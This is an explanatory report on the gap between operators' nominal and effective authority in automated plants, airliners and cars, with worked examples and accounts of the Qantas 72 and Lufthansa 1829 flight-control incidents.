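# Nominal and effective operator authority in automated control systems

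## The operator's role in an automatically controlled plant or aircraft

Nominal authority is what rules, procedures or a job description entitle an operator (the person at the controls, including a pilot) to decide or do. Effective authority is what the operator can in practice make the system do, given the situation and the time available. The two can differ in nuclear power plants, airliners and other automated systems. For example, a pilot or reactor operator may be entitled to take over from the automation but unable to do so. The subject belongs mainly to human factors, the field between engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines.

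### Feedback loops

Most automatic control works by feedback. A sensor measures a quantity in the process, such as temperature, water level or speed. A controller compares the measurement with the desired value, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or hydraulic jack, applies the correction, the process responds, and the sensor measures again.

A car's cruise control is an everyday case. The driver sets 100 km/h, the car starts up a hill, and the speed drops to 97. The error e is now 3 km/h, and the controller opens the throttle by an amount u. A common rule for computing u is

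u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt

where Kp and Ki are constants that the engineer chooses. The first term responds to the error at this moment. With that term alone the car would settle a little under 100 for as long as the hill lasted, because the extra throttle would shrink along with the error that called for it. The second term adds up past error, so it can hold the throttle open after the speed is back at 100.

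The formula does not represent the cause of the error, so a hill, a headwind and a dragging brake all lead to more throttle. Slowing the car with the brake pedal would too, except that in ordinary cars the pedal also switches the cruise control off. Pressing the accelerator usually speeds the car up but leaves the cruise control on, and the car drifts back to its set speed once the driver's foot comes off. The driver can override the system in both cases, but only in ways that an engineer provided for.

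In manual control, a person can also act as the controller in the feedback loop. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer for people who work with air-defence systems, depicts a loop in which displays show the state of the equipment, the operator perceives it, decides what to do and moves a control, and the displays change. Automation takes the operator out of the controller's position and gives them a different one.

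### Supervisory control

Researchers call the new position supervisory control. The operator sets goals, watches, and steps in when needed, while a computer controls the process from moment to moment. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose work Hawley and colleagues summarise, defined it as operators "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that is itself connected to the process through sensors and actuators. He came to the idea through spaceflight, where a signal to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours to arrive, so nobody on the ground can steer it by hand. Sheridan proposed dividing the control, with people on the ground sending goals and a computer on board closing the loop. The same division also describes much of the work done on Earth, where there is no such delay.

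In Sheridan's scheme, the operator normally works with one computer, which takes commands and offers advice, and that computer instructs a second one, which runs the process. This leaves the operator five tasks: planning what the system should do, teaching the computer to do it, monitoring the result, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from what happened. The operator can intervene by taking direct control of the process or by giving the computer new instructions, such as a new target, but in the second case still depends on the automation to carry them out.

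Automated systems differ in how much they leave the operator to decide. Sheridan's ten-point scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. The operator nominally has a say at both levels, but if the operator does not respond, the computer acts only at level 6.

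Operators of automated systems often have less to do from minute to minute but more to look at, since these systems tend to have more components and every component has a status. Hawley and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of the job to designers who automate whatever they can and leave people the functions that were too hard or too expensive to automate. Designers then justify keeping a person on the grounds that someone must be there if the machine fails. The result can be a job that combines heavy responsibility with long stretches of very little activity, which people do not handle well. The laboratory vigilance studies cited in the primer found that even highly motivated operators struggle to keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because an operator can write down a reading without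 thinking about what it means.

To notice that the automation has gone wrong, the operator has to know what it should be doing. But if designers could specify the correct behaviour completely, a computer could check for it faster and more reliably than a person can. Hawley and colleagues conclude that people add little where everything is determined in advance, and more as the situation becomes less predictable. By that reasoning, the operator is there for the cases the designers did not foresee, which are also the hardest to train for.

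### What is automatic in a pressurised-water reactor

A pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, keeps the water around its fuel under enough pressure to keep it liquid. In the steam generators, that water boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine.

Ordinary feedback loops do much of the routine regulation. Heaters and water sprays in a tank called the pressuriser hold the pressure steady. Other loops adjust valves and pumps to keep the water in the pressuriser and steam generators at the right level. Control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction, can move automatically to keep the coolant temperature near its setpoint as the turbine's load changes. The operators start up the reactor, adjust the amount of boron (another neutron absorber) dissolved in the water, line up pumps and valves, and test equipment. They can also switch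 many of the controllers from automatic to manual.

Designers keep the protection system largely separate from the systems that regulate the plant. It compares measurements with fixed limits, usually through several redundant channels, and trips the reactor when enough channels detect that the plant has crossed a limit. A trip opens breakers, which cuts power to the mechanisms that hold the control rods up, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. The operators can also trip the reactor with a switch in the control room.

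After a trip ends the chain reaction, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and roughly 1 percent some hours later, which is enough to damage a core without cooling. Further automatic signals therefore start emergency systems. If pressure in the reactor falls too low, emergency core cooling pumps inject borated water; if the steam generators lose their normal supply, auxiliary pumps feed them. This first response is largely automatic, but over the following minutes and hours the crew works through written procedures, establishes what has happened, decides when to throttle or stop the emergency pumps, and brings the plant to a cold, stable state. Designs differ in how much of this they leave to the crew, and some newer ones need very little action from the crew for a long time.

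### What is automatic in an airliner

On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick or control column sends electrical signals to flight-control computers, which command the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Many of these computers also include envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude or load. Other airliners, such as the Boeing 737, still connect the pilot's column to the main control surfaces mechanically, with hydraulic power to help.

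The autopilot sits above this layer. It can hold a heading or an altitude, or follow an entire route the crew has entered into a flight management computer. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed or a chosen power setting. Trimming an airliner means tilting its whole horizontal tail surface to balance the aircraft, so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. Pilots can trim with a switch, and on many types with a wheel. The autopilot trims automatically when engaged, and most fly-by-wire computers do so even when the pilot is flying by hand.

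When a pilot sets a new altitude, the autopilot calculates the pitch needed to reach it, the flight-control computers calculate how far to move the elevators, and the actuators move them that far. Each of these is a feedback loop. The pilot supplies only the altitude, which is the setpoint for the top loop, and each lower loop gets its setpoint from the one above.

Pilots still do a lot directly. They taxi, fly nearly all take-offs and most landings by hand, select flaps and landing gear, choose the automation's modes and decide where to go if the weather turns bad. They can disconnect the autopilot at once with a button on the stick or column. In a 737, this leaves the pilot with a mechanical connection to the elevators. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs still pass through the flight-control computers, so "manual" flight means giving instructions to those computers instead of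 to the autopilot.

### Who is formally in charge

The basic rule for aircraft in the United States is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. Under the text current in June 2026, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, to the extent the emergency requires, but must send a written report afterwards if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one. An airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the pilot in command "full control and authority", without limitation, over the other crew members and their duties during the flight.

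Nuclear regulation puts the operator in charge more indirectly, because most of its duties fall on the licensee, the company that holds the plant's licence. Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of licenses*, forbids the licensee to let anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls. Nobody may operate other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls. While a unit is running, one licensed person must be at the controls at all times and a senior operator must be in the control room. A site with a single operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Section 55.53 of the same title, also headed *Conditions of licenses*, limits each operator's licence to a single facility and to the controls that the licence specifies.

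The emergency provision is in paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54. In the text that the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had on its website in 2009, a licensee may take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or a technical specification when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety". Technical specifications are the operating limits written into the licence, such as which safety equipment has to be working. A further test applies: no action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection may be immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator, at the least, to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. (At a permanently closed plant a certified fuel handler may approve it instead.)

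The NRC proposed this provision as a clarification. *Staff Requirements*, by the Commission's secretary, Samuel Chilk (1982), records a 5–0 vote on 15 July 1982 to publish the proposal. Section 50.54(x) gives the power to depart from the rules to the company, subject to the senior operator's approval, whereas the pilot's rule, Section 91.3, gives it to a named individual.

Nuclear rules are changing quickly, but this provision has so far been kept. The law firm K&L Gates reports in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that in March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to a licence for commercial reactors. Its section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility licensee requirements*, current in July 2026, repeats the emergency clause almost word for word. Other passages in that section move further from the traditional control room. When a plant adjusts its output to follow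 grid demand, a licensed person, an automatic protection system or an automated control system must be able to refuse demands that could challenge safe operation. Part 53 also creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, roughly those designed to limit an accident without help from operators. At these plants, anyone employed in a position that may involve handling the controls has a general licence under the Code's *Generally licensed reactor operators* section, provided they observe its restrictions.

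Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a further proposal, 553 pages long and dated 1 July 2026, that would rewrite core parts of the existing framework, including Part 50. Commission review of a final rule is planned for around the turn of the year. The NRC has also proposed another set of rules for microreactors. It asked for public comment on remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

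The emergency powers in these rules are permissions that determine whose decision counts and which written requirements it may override. When a senior operator approves a departure from a technical specification, the approval removes a legal obstacle, but it does not open a valve held shut by an interlock (a device that blocks a command until set conditions are met). A captain has the same final authority whether or not the instruments are readable, and whether ten minutes or ten seconds remain to act. The rules therefore do not establish what a person who is permitted to intervene needs in order to be able to do so.

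## How research separates authority from the ability to intervene

In 2012, researchers from HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, published a framework that separates a person's permission to act from three things people often confuse with it: the ability to act, actual control, and responsibility for the result. Most of their examples involved cars, but they also drew on aviation and intended the definitions to apply to any system in which a person and a machine share the work.

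### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In the framework, ability is having the means and skill to perceive what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. A well-trained pilot who is two seconds short of the time needed to recover lacks the ability to do so, as does a reactor operator who needs a valve turned by hand and has nobody to send. Authority is what someone is permitted to do. System designers usually assign it in advance, and it corresponds to what this report calls nominal authority. Control is actually influencing events so that the situation develops, or stays, as the person wants. Responsibility is both a duty assigned in advance to motivate the right actions and the basis for holding the person to account afterwards. The responsibility that operators feel can differ from the responsibility that others hold them to.

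The researchers further divided authority into control authority, which is permission to carry out a certain share of the control, and change authority, which is permission to alter the shares. A pilot who presses the autopilot disconnect button uses change authority, and then flies by hand under control authority. A person can have one without the other, as when a train passenger may pull the emergency handle but not drive the train.

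HAVEit's cars had three modes. In one the driver did most of the driving, in another adaptive cruise control kept a set distance from the car ahead, and in the third the car largely drove itself. The driver could switch between them. The automation could normally only suggest a switch, but it could start handing control back when it was reaching its limits or detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could also take more control to brake in an emergency, or to bring the car to a safe stop if the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alarms.

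Even with both ability and authority, a person has no control until they act. A driver who is able and allowed to steer is not in control of the steering while their hands are in their lap. This becomes dangerous during a handover. If the driver believes the car is steering, but the car's software has registered the driver as in charge, nobody steers. The researchers called this a control deficit. In the opposite case, a control surplus, both steer at once. They considered a surplus easier to handle in a highly automated car, because a clear switch towards the driver resolves it.

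Pressing a button can cause a deficit if the driver assumes the press has completed the handover but the automation cannot carry it out. HAVEit's engineers therefore had the automation keep driving until it detected signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a less automated mode.

The framework also recommends an order of size:

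responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability, authority (permission to act) and responsibility each refer to a portion of the control task. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they had no authority to influence, and unwise to give them authority to do something they cannot do. Nobody's responsibility should therefore exceed their ability.

The researchers knowingly broke the second half of this rule. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, their automation took over, but the driver kept the authority to take back control. Liability law and vehicle regulations at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

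Letting authority exceed ability is also practical, because ability depends on the situation, which rule-makers cannot know in advance. If section 91.3 gave captains final authority only in emergencies they could handle, someone would have to work out which emergencies those were while the aircraft was in trouble. Broad authority avoids that problem, although it also permits bad interventions. Making responsibility equally broad is harder to defend, because the captain then answers for events that nobody on board could have changed.

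### A worked example

The HAVEit researchers represented control as a scale on which the person's share and the machine's share should add up to 100 percent. In a hypothetical plant with ten equally important feedback loops, one operator is responsible for all ten and may switch any of them to manual, but can keep up with only four at a time. The operator has 100 percent of the responsibility and authority but only 40 percent of the ability. This meets the first half of the rule, that responsibility should not exceed authority, but fails the second half, that authority should not exceed ability, by 60 percentage points.

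While the automation is running six loops or more, the mismatch has no visible effect. Let h be the share of the control that the operator is handling and m the share that the automation is handling. When the two together fall short of the whole task,

control deficit = 100 − h − m

Since h cannot rise above 40, the automation has to handle at least 60. If a fault leaves it with five loops, then m = 50 and the deficit is 10, so nobody is controlling one loop. If the automation shuts down, or the operator switches everything to manual, then m = 0 and the deficit is 60. The operator's nominal authority is 100 percent in all these cases, but their effective authority over manual control is only 40.

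The plant's managers could limit the operator's responsibility and authority to four loops, but somebody would still have to be responsible for the other six. They could put three such operators on the shift, who could together handle twelve loops if they did not interfere with one another. Or the designers could ensure that the automation never hands back more than four loops at once. The percentages only illustrate the relationship, since a task such as landing an aircraft cannot be measured in percentages, and in a real plant one neglected loop may matter more than the other nine.

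### The double bind

Researchers call it a responsibility–authority double bind when an operator is responsible for an outcome without having enough authority over it. The HAVEit researchers credited the idea to two 2002 works on learning from accidents, Woods and Cook's *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* and Dekker's *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*. But David Woods had already used the term in a 1985 article, when he was working at a research centre of Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer.

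Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, considered a hypothetical expert system, a computer program that diagnoses a problem and recommends a solution. The user supplies the data the program requests, then accepts or overrides its answer. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority to override "in principle", but Woods asked whether the user also has it in practice. He saw a danger that people would not judge the program's answers on their merits. Some would always reject them, perhaps after finding a reason to call the machine unreliable. Others would stop overriding them under any circumstances, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

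Woods contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally receives both the authority and the responsibility. He also quoted a complaint about chip-design software that did the whole layout but left five wires unconnected. The engineer had to finish the job without knowing why the program had put anything where it did, and so had to rethink the layout from the beginning. Woods's main case was a thought experiment, but he cited earlier reports of the same problem, including a 1976 report on automation at the steelmaker Hoogovens.

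*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines the double bind as being responsible for the outcome without the authority to take the actions one considers necessary. It also quotes *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), which holds that people must retain "effective authority" if they are to stay responsible for safe operation.

Hirschhorn studied a nuclear power plant where managers, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, required staff to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers who followed a faulty procedure did a bad job, but departing from it broke the rule, and waiting for formal permission held up production. They secretly worked around the policy, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". *Failure to adapt or adaptations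 that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a similar bind, in which operators can go wrong by sticking to a procedure that needs adapting or by adapting it badly.

The workers at this plant often knew what to do and had the means to do it, but lacked permission. The user of an expert system has permission, but Woods and colleagues argued that the program has taken over the effective authority because it controls how the problem gets solved, even if its designers call its output advice. The term "double bind" thus covers two problems, a lack of nominal authority and a lack of effective authority. Managers can fix the first by changing a rule, but a new rule would not help the user of the expert system. In hindsight, that user can be wrong by rejecting a correct answer, by following an incorrect one, or by rightly rejecting an incorrect one and then failing to solve the problem alone.

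### Responsibility without delegation

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, applies the idea to function allocation, the division of tasks among the people and machines in a system. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), she told a conference that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Section 91.3 keeps that responsibility with the pilot in command, even when the automation has the authority to fly. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) point out in the NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that this separation creates work, because whoever is responsible has to monitor whoever or whatever is acting.

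Pritchett's tests for a sound allocation include whether each person or machine can perform each of its assigned tasks, and whether it can perform them all together. The second test matters because automation tends to reach its limits in unusual conditions, so it hands work back when the crew already has the most to do. The allocation also has to account for monitoring. In research on spacewalks that Pritchett cites, checking the robots' work could take astronauts longer than doing it themselves.

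Pritchett (2024) reduced the problem to two questions. First, could a person recognise that the automation was failing, given the information available at the time and what the operator knows about the automation? Second, could that person then take control and recover, given human reaction time and how fast the system changes? If the answer to either is no, telling operators to pay closer attention will not help. Pritchett objects to blaming such failures on complacency, as though the operator had a moral defect. Her questions also define more precisely the difficulty Bainbridge saw in leaving operators responsible for abnormal conditions in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

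Researchers disagree about how much of this inability is innate. Pritchett told the conference that humans are poor monitors and cited a 1951 report by the US National Research Council. Neogi and colleagues reply to such readings that the report makes a narrower claim, that humans are poor passive monitors. If they are right, some of the failures come from jobs in which people have nothing to do but watch, and designers could change those jobs.

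Pilots also intervene successfully much of the time. Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on about 20 percent of normal airline flights and that crews typically handle them as part of routine work. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in over 45 percent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Because the analysis included only successes, it cannot show how often pilots in similar trouble were unable to intervene. According to Pritchett, just over half of accidents involve a technical failure that the pilots could not resolve.

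### Levels of automation

The ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 is the best-known attempt to grade how much a person still decides. Below level 5, the computer at most lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one, and the person decides and acts. At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts without asking. It always informs the operator afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program determines that it should at level 9.

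At level 6, the operator's authority may be only nominal. Suppose the computer allows 20 seconds for a veto. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the proposal, 15 to check it against the instruments and 3 to decide and press the button. That takes 23 seconds, so the computer will act before the operator has finished. The operator could press the button straight away, but only by rejecting the proposal without judging it, which is one of the habits that Woods described. If the operator is busy and never sees the proposal, the record will show only that nobody objected.

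Level 5 gives better protection because the automation acts only with the operator's approval, but this holds only if waiting is safe. If the plant needs action within 20 seconds and the operator cannot check the proposal in that time, the operator must either approve it without checking it or let the situation get worse. The operator's effective authority therefore depends on the level and also on how long the check takes, what the operator can see and what happens in the meantime.

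In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A reactor trip is automatic at all four. A ground-proximity warning system in an airliner measures the aircraft's height, works out that terrain is too close and issues a warning to pull up, but the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. They advised designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of errors.

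The four stages make it easier to see how an operator can have the final decision but little basis for making it. If the automation has selected and interpreted all the data, the operator may have no independent information to check its conclusion against.

Critics object to treating control as a fixed sum, in which whatever the machine gains, the person loses. For example, Pritchett classes fly-by-wire, which converts stick movements into control-surface movements, as fully automated, yet the pilot still decides where the aircraft goes. Neogi and colleagues make a related complaint that assigning each task to the human or the machine, whichever is better at it, leaves out how the two work together. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that levels of autonomy had been unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

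The level of automation also may not show who is actually in charge. Pritchett notes that a system that only gives advice may have effective control if the person using it is too busy to check that advice, while a crew may constantly override a highly automated system.

Part of the fixed-sum objection disappears if designers grade one function at a time. Moving the control surfaces is then at the top of the scale, and choosing a heading can be at the bottom without contradiction. HAVEit's shares add up to 100 percent only as a target, and deficits and surpluses are departures from that target. The framework also treats ability separately from control, and ability has no fixed sum. A clearer display can increase what the operator is able to handle, and a confusing one can reduce it, without changing how much control the automation has.

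An operator's effective authority therefore has to be assessed from what they can do in a given situation. The FAA (2020) stated in a presentation that if the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, the pilot must have the knowledge and skills, and the design must make it possible to intervene. For operators in general, the command has to reach the equipment, and the automation must not undo it. The operator has to be able to tell what the system is doing early enough to act, and must still have the skill to take over. The decision to override also has to be sound, since a successful intervention can leave the plant or aircraft worse off than the automation would have.

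## Whether the operator's command reaches the equipment

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers combine the pilot's input with other data before the tail's control surfaces move. The control path is the chain of switches, computers, power supplies and actuators between an operator's input and the process. If the path fails, or if a computer along it gives something else priority over the operator's input, the operator's skill and authority make no difference.

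### From the sidestick to the elevators

The elevators are the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch an aircraft's nose up or down. On the Airbus A330, three primary and two secondary computers move the elevators and the other control surfaces. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) describes in detail how the computers work.

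When the pilot pulls the sidestick back, the signal goes to the primary computers, one of which acts as master. The master uses the stick's position and measurements such as speed and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) to calculate how far each control surface should move. It sends the result to the computer that controls the elevators, which is normally the master itself. That computer drives the hydraulic actuators, and position sensors report how far the elevators have moved.

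Airbus designed this path to keep working when parts of it fail. If the first primary computer fails, the second takes over the elevators. If that one fails too, the two secondary computers take over. Each computer has two channels that do the same calculation separately, and if their results keep disagreeing, the computer hands over to another. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so a programming error in one is less likely to appear in the other.

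Rules called control laws determine how the computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The smaller A320 family has different computers but the same basic laws, which the German accident investigators, the BFU (2015), describe in an interim report. Normal law provides all the envelope protections, alternate law provides only some of them, and direct law provides none. The computers leave normal law automatically when faults prevent them from protecting the aircraft reliably.

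High angle-of-attack protection is designed to prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. On the Airbus A321, three external vanes swivel with the airflow and measure this angle. The computers compare it with two thresholds, AlphaProt and the higher AlphaMax. Both thresholds fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

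If the pilot is flying by hand, the protection activates when the measured angle of attack reaches AlphaProt. If the autopilot is flying, it disconnects one degree above AlphaProt and the protection then activates at once. The stick then selects an angle of attack. With the stick released, the computers move the elevators until the measured angle returns to AlphaProt. With the stick fully back, they allow at most AlphaMax. The protection also stops the tail from trimming further nose-up.

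This is a feedback loop like the one in cruise control. The pilot still supplies the setpoint, but only within a range that Airbus chose.

### Hard limits and soft limits

AlphaMax is a hard limit, which the pilot cannot exceed while the protection is active. Boeing gave its 777 soft limits. As the aircraft nears one, the pilot gets warnings and the control column becomes heavier to pull, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit. The 777 also has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that shuts off the primary flight computers and leaves a direct link from the controls to the surfaces. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), by Captain Ron Rogers and his committee at the Air Line Pilots Association, compared the two approaches and noted that Airbus had no similar way to put an aircraft readily into direct mode.

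Hard limits let pilots use all the performance the computers allow without judging where the limit is. The committee tested this with an A330 in Toulouse and a 777 in Seattle, flying the escape manoeuvre for when a warning system detects terrain ahead. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot raises the nose at about three degrees per second, to avoid stalling or overstressing the aircraft, and then tries to hold it at the point where the stick shaker (a device that rattles the column near a stall) comes on. An A330 pilot applies full thrust and pulls the stick all the way back.

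The test pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the A330. The committee found no distinct advantage for either aircraft when it compared how they performed without the pilots correcting as they went. No US airline was teaching the full-back-stick procedure that Airbus recommended, because none had thought it prudent.

The committee still preferred soft limits because pilots might one day need the aircraft's full capability in a situation the designers had not foreseen. It called this a subjective judgement. Its best example was recovery from a steep dive. The A320's computers limit the load on the airframe to 2.5 g, or two and a half times normal gravity. In a simulator, the crew of an older Boeing 727 pulled between 3.5 and 4 g to recover from a severe upset. They still lost more than 5,000 feet, and would have lost considerably more at 2.5 g.

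Airframes have strength in reserve. US rules require at least 50 percent above the design limit, which for the A320 gives 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 g. The committee calculated that a lighter aircraft might withstand more. At a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds, 3.75 g corresponds to a total load of about 636,560 pounds. If the aircraft has burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds, the same load corresponds to

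636,560 / 130,000 ≈ 4.9 g

After talking to Airbus's head of engineering, the committee conceded that no engineering analysis supported the higher figure. The lower weight would also not benefit some parts, such as an engine mount, which has to hold up the same engine however much fuel is left.

Boeing's solution might also not suit an Airbus. Unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan suggested that a gradual increase in force works poorly on a control that moves as little as a sidestick, so Airbus may not have been able to use it.

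Pushing the throttles fully forward likewise gives only the most thrust that the engine's computer allows, which can be less than the engine can produce. One airline had limited its A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust per engine, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. In one set of simulated wind-shear encounters after take-off, an A320 with roughly 10 percent more thrust lost an average of 395 feet instead of 495. The committee accepted such limits for routine flying, where they save fuel and reduce engine wear, but wanted pilots to be able to override them in an emergency. Pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-90 could already do so by pushing the throttles through a bar to get extra thrust.

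The union had an interest in pilots' authority, just as Airbus has an interest in selling aircraft with hard limits. On its website, Airbus reports an 89 percent reduction in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but it does not give a baseline or explain how it calculated the figure. Newer airliners also differ from older ones in their displays, warning systems and crew training, so the protections may not account for all of the improvement. The figure also cannot settle the argument over hard and soft limits, because Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft that have envelope protection.

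Protections also depend on their sensors. In November 2008, an A320 on a test flight stalled and crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew were checking the aircraft's low-speed behaviour at a fairly low altitude and did not know that ice had blocked its angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft's stall protection did not prevent the stall. Bad sensor data can also activate the protection when the aircraft is nowhere near a stall.

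### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air-data units, which supply the flight-control computers with measurements such as speed and angle of attack, began producing bursts of false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Two minutes after the false values began, the aircraft abruptly pitched 8.4 degrees nose-down.

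The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick. The aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it dropped about 150 feet. The controls then worked normally again, and the aircraft had lost 690 feet by the time he recovered. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, this time to 3.5 degrees, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds. The aircraft lost another 400 feet. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

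The cause was a gap in the rules for filtering out bad data. The computers checked the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two jumped away from the median of the three, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that air-data unit for the rest of the flight. The gap was at the end of the 1.2 seconds, when the computers used the next average without first comparing it with the third reading.

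A false spike shorter than a second therefore started the 1.2-second hold without getting the unit rejected. If the same unit produced another spike that was present as the hold ended, the computers accepted it as genuine. Airbus's engineers reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with a false reading of 50.6 degrees from one sensor and a correct 2.3 degrees from the other:

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

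An airliner at that angle would be deep in a stall. High angle-of-attack protection therefore commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A separate function, which counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angles of attack, added another 6 degrees. Airbus calculated that both functions were active for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and about 2.8 seconds in the second, and that the stick had no influence on the aircraft's pitch during those periods.

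Switching to a spare computer did not prevent a second pitch-down. During the first pitch-down, the outputs of the first primary computer's two channels differed because they had sampled the spike at slightly different moments, so control of the elevators passed to the second primary computer. When the second pitch-down began, that computer was applying the same rules to the same false data, and it produced the same result. Further faults then put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the high angle-of-attack protection, so the second pitch-down was milder.

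The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this flaw could have had a worse outcome. Below 500 feet, the protection waits two seconds before acting, and the system rejects a unit if its false reading lasts more than one second. The other function works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours without another known case, and Airbus has since rewritten the rules. Still, the captain, who had reacted at once with the right input, could not affect the aircraft's pitch until the false figure had faded from the calculation.

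### Lufthansa flight 1829

On Qantas 72, the pilot regained control before he had time to try anything else. The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 had to spend almost an hour counteracting a protection that should not have been active.

On 5 November 2014, the A321 was flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. As it climbed through about 19,500 feet, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze with their readings at about 4.5 degrees, a plausible value in a climb. The computers check for a reading that differs from the others, and these two agreed.

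AlphaProt fell as the aircraft accelerated. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot shortly before 31,000 feet, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the frozen reading, and the protection activated. The computers lowered the nose to reduce the angle of attack. The frozen vanes could not register any reduction, so the computers kept lowering the nose.

The co-pilot gradually pulled the stick back to three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds he told the captain, who took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose came up, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, 4,000 feet below where it had started. During the descent, the computers had rejected the third air-data unit, the only one with a working vane, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

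Holding altitude now took about two-thirds of full back-stick. The autopilot would not engage, and the crew found nothing in their emergency handbook for the situation. They reset two of the computers, which didn't help, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians. After a fault message about the third sensor, they switched off the third air-data unit, but that made no difference, so they switched it on again. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that the first two sensors might be frozen and suggested switching off both of their air-data units. Five minutes later they added that switching off only the second might be enough. The crew did that at 8:59, and the aircraft went into alternate law. After almost 54 minutes, they could let go of the stick, and the autopilot worked again. They landed safely in Munich.

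Full back-stick was enough on this flight, but it might not have been at a higher speed. When the captain took over, the largest angle of attack he could command was AlphaMax, which had been 5.8 degrees when the autopilot disconnected and was falling as the aircraft sped up. If AlphaMax had fallen below the 4.5 degrees indicated by the frozen vanes, even a full pull would have commanded a smaller angle than the indicated one, and the computers would have continued to lower the nose.

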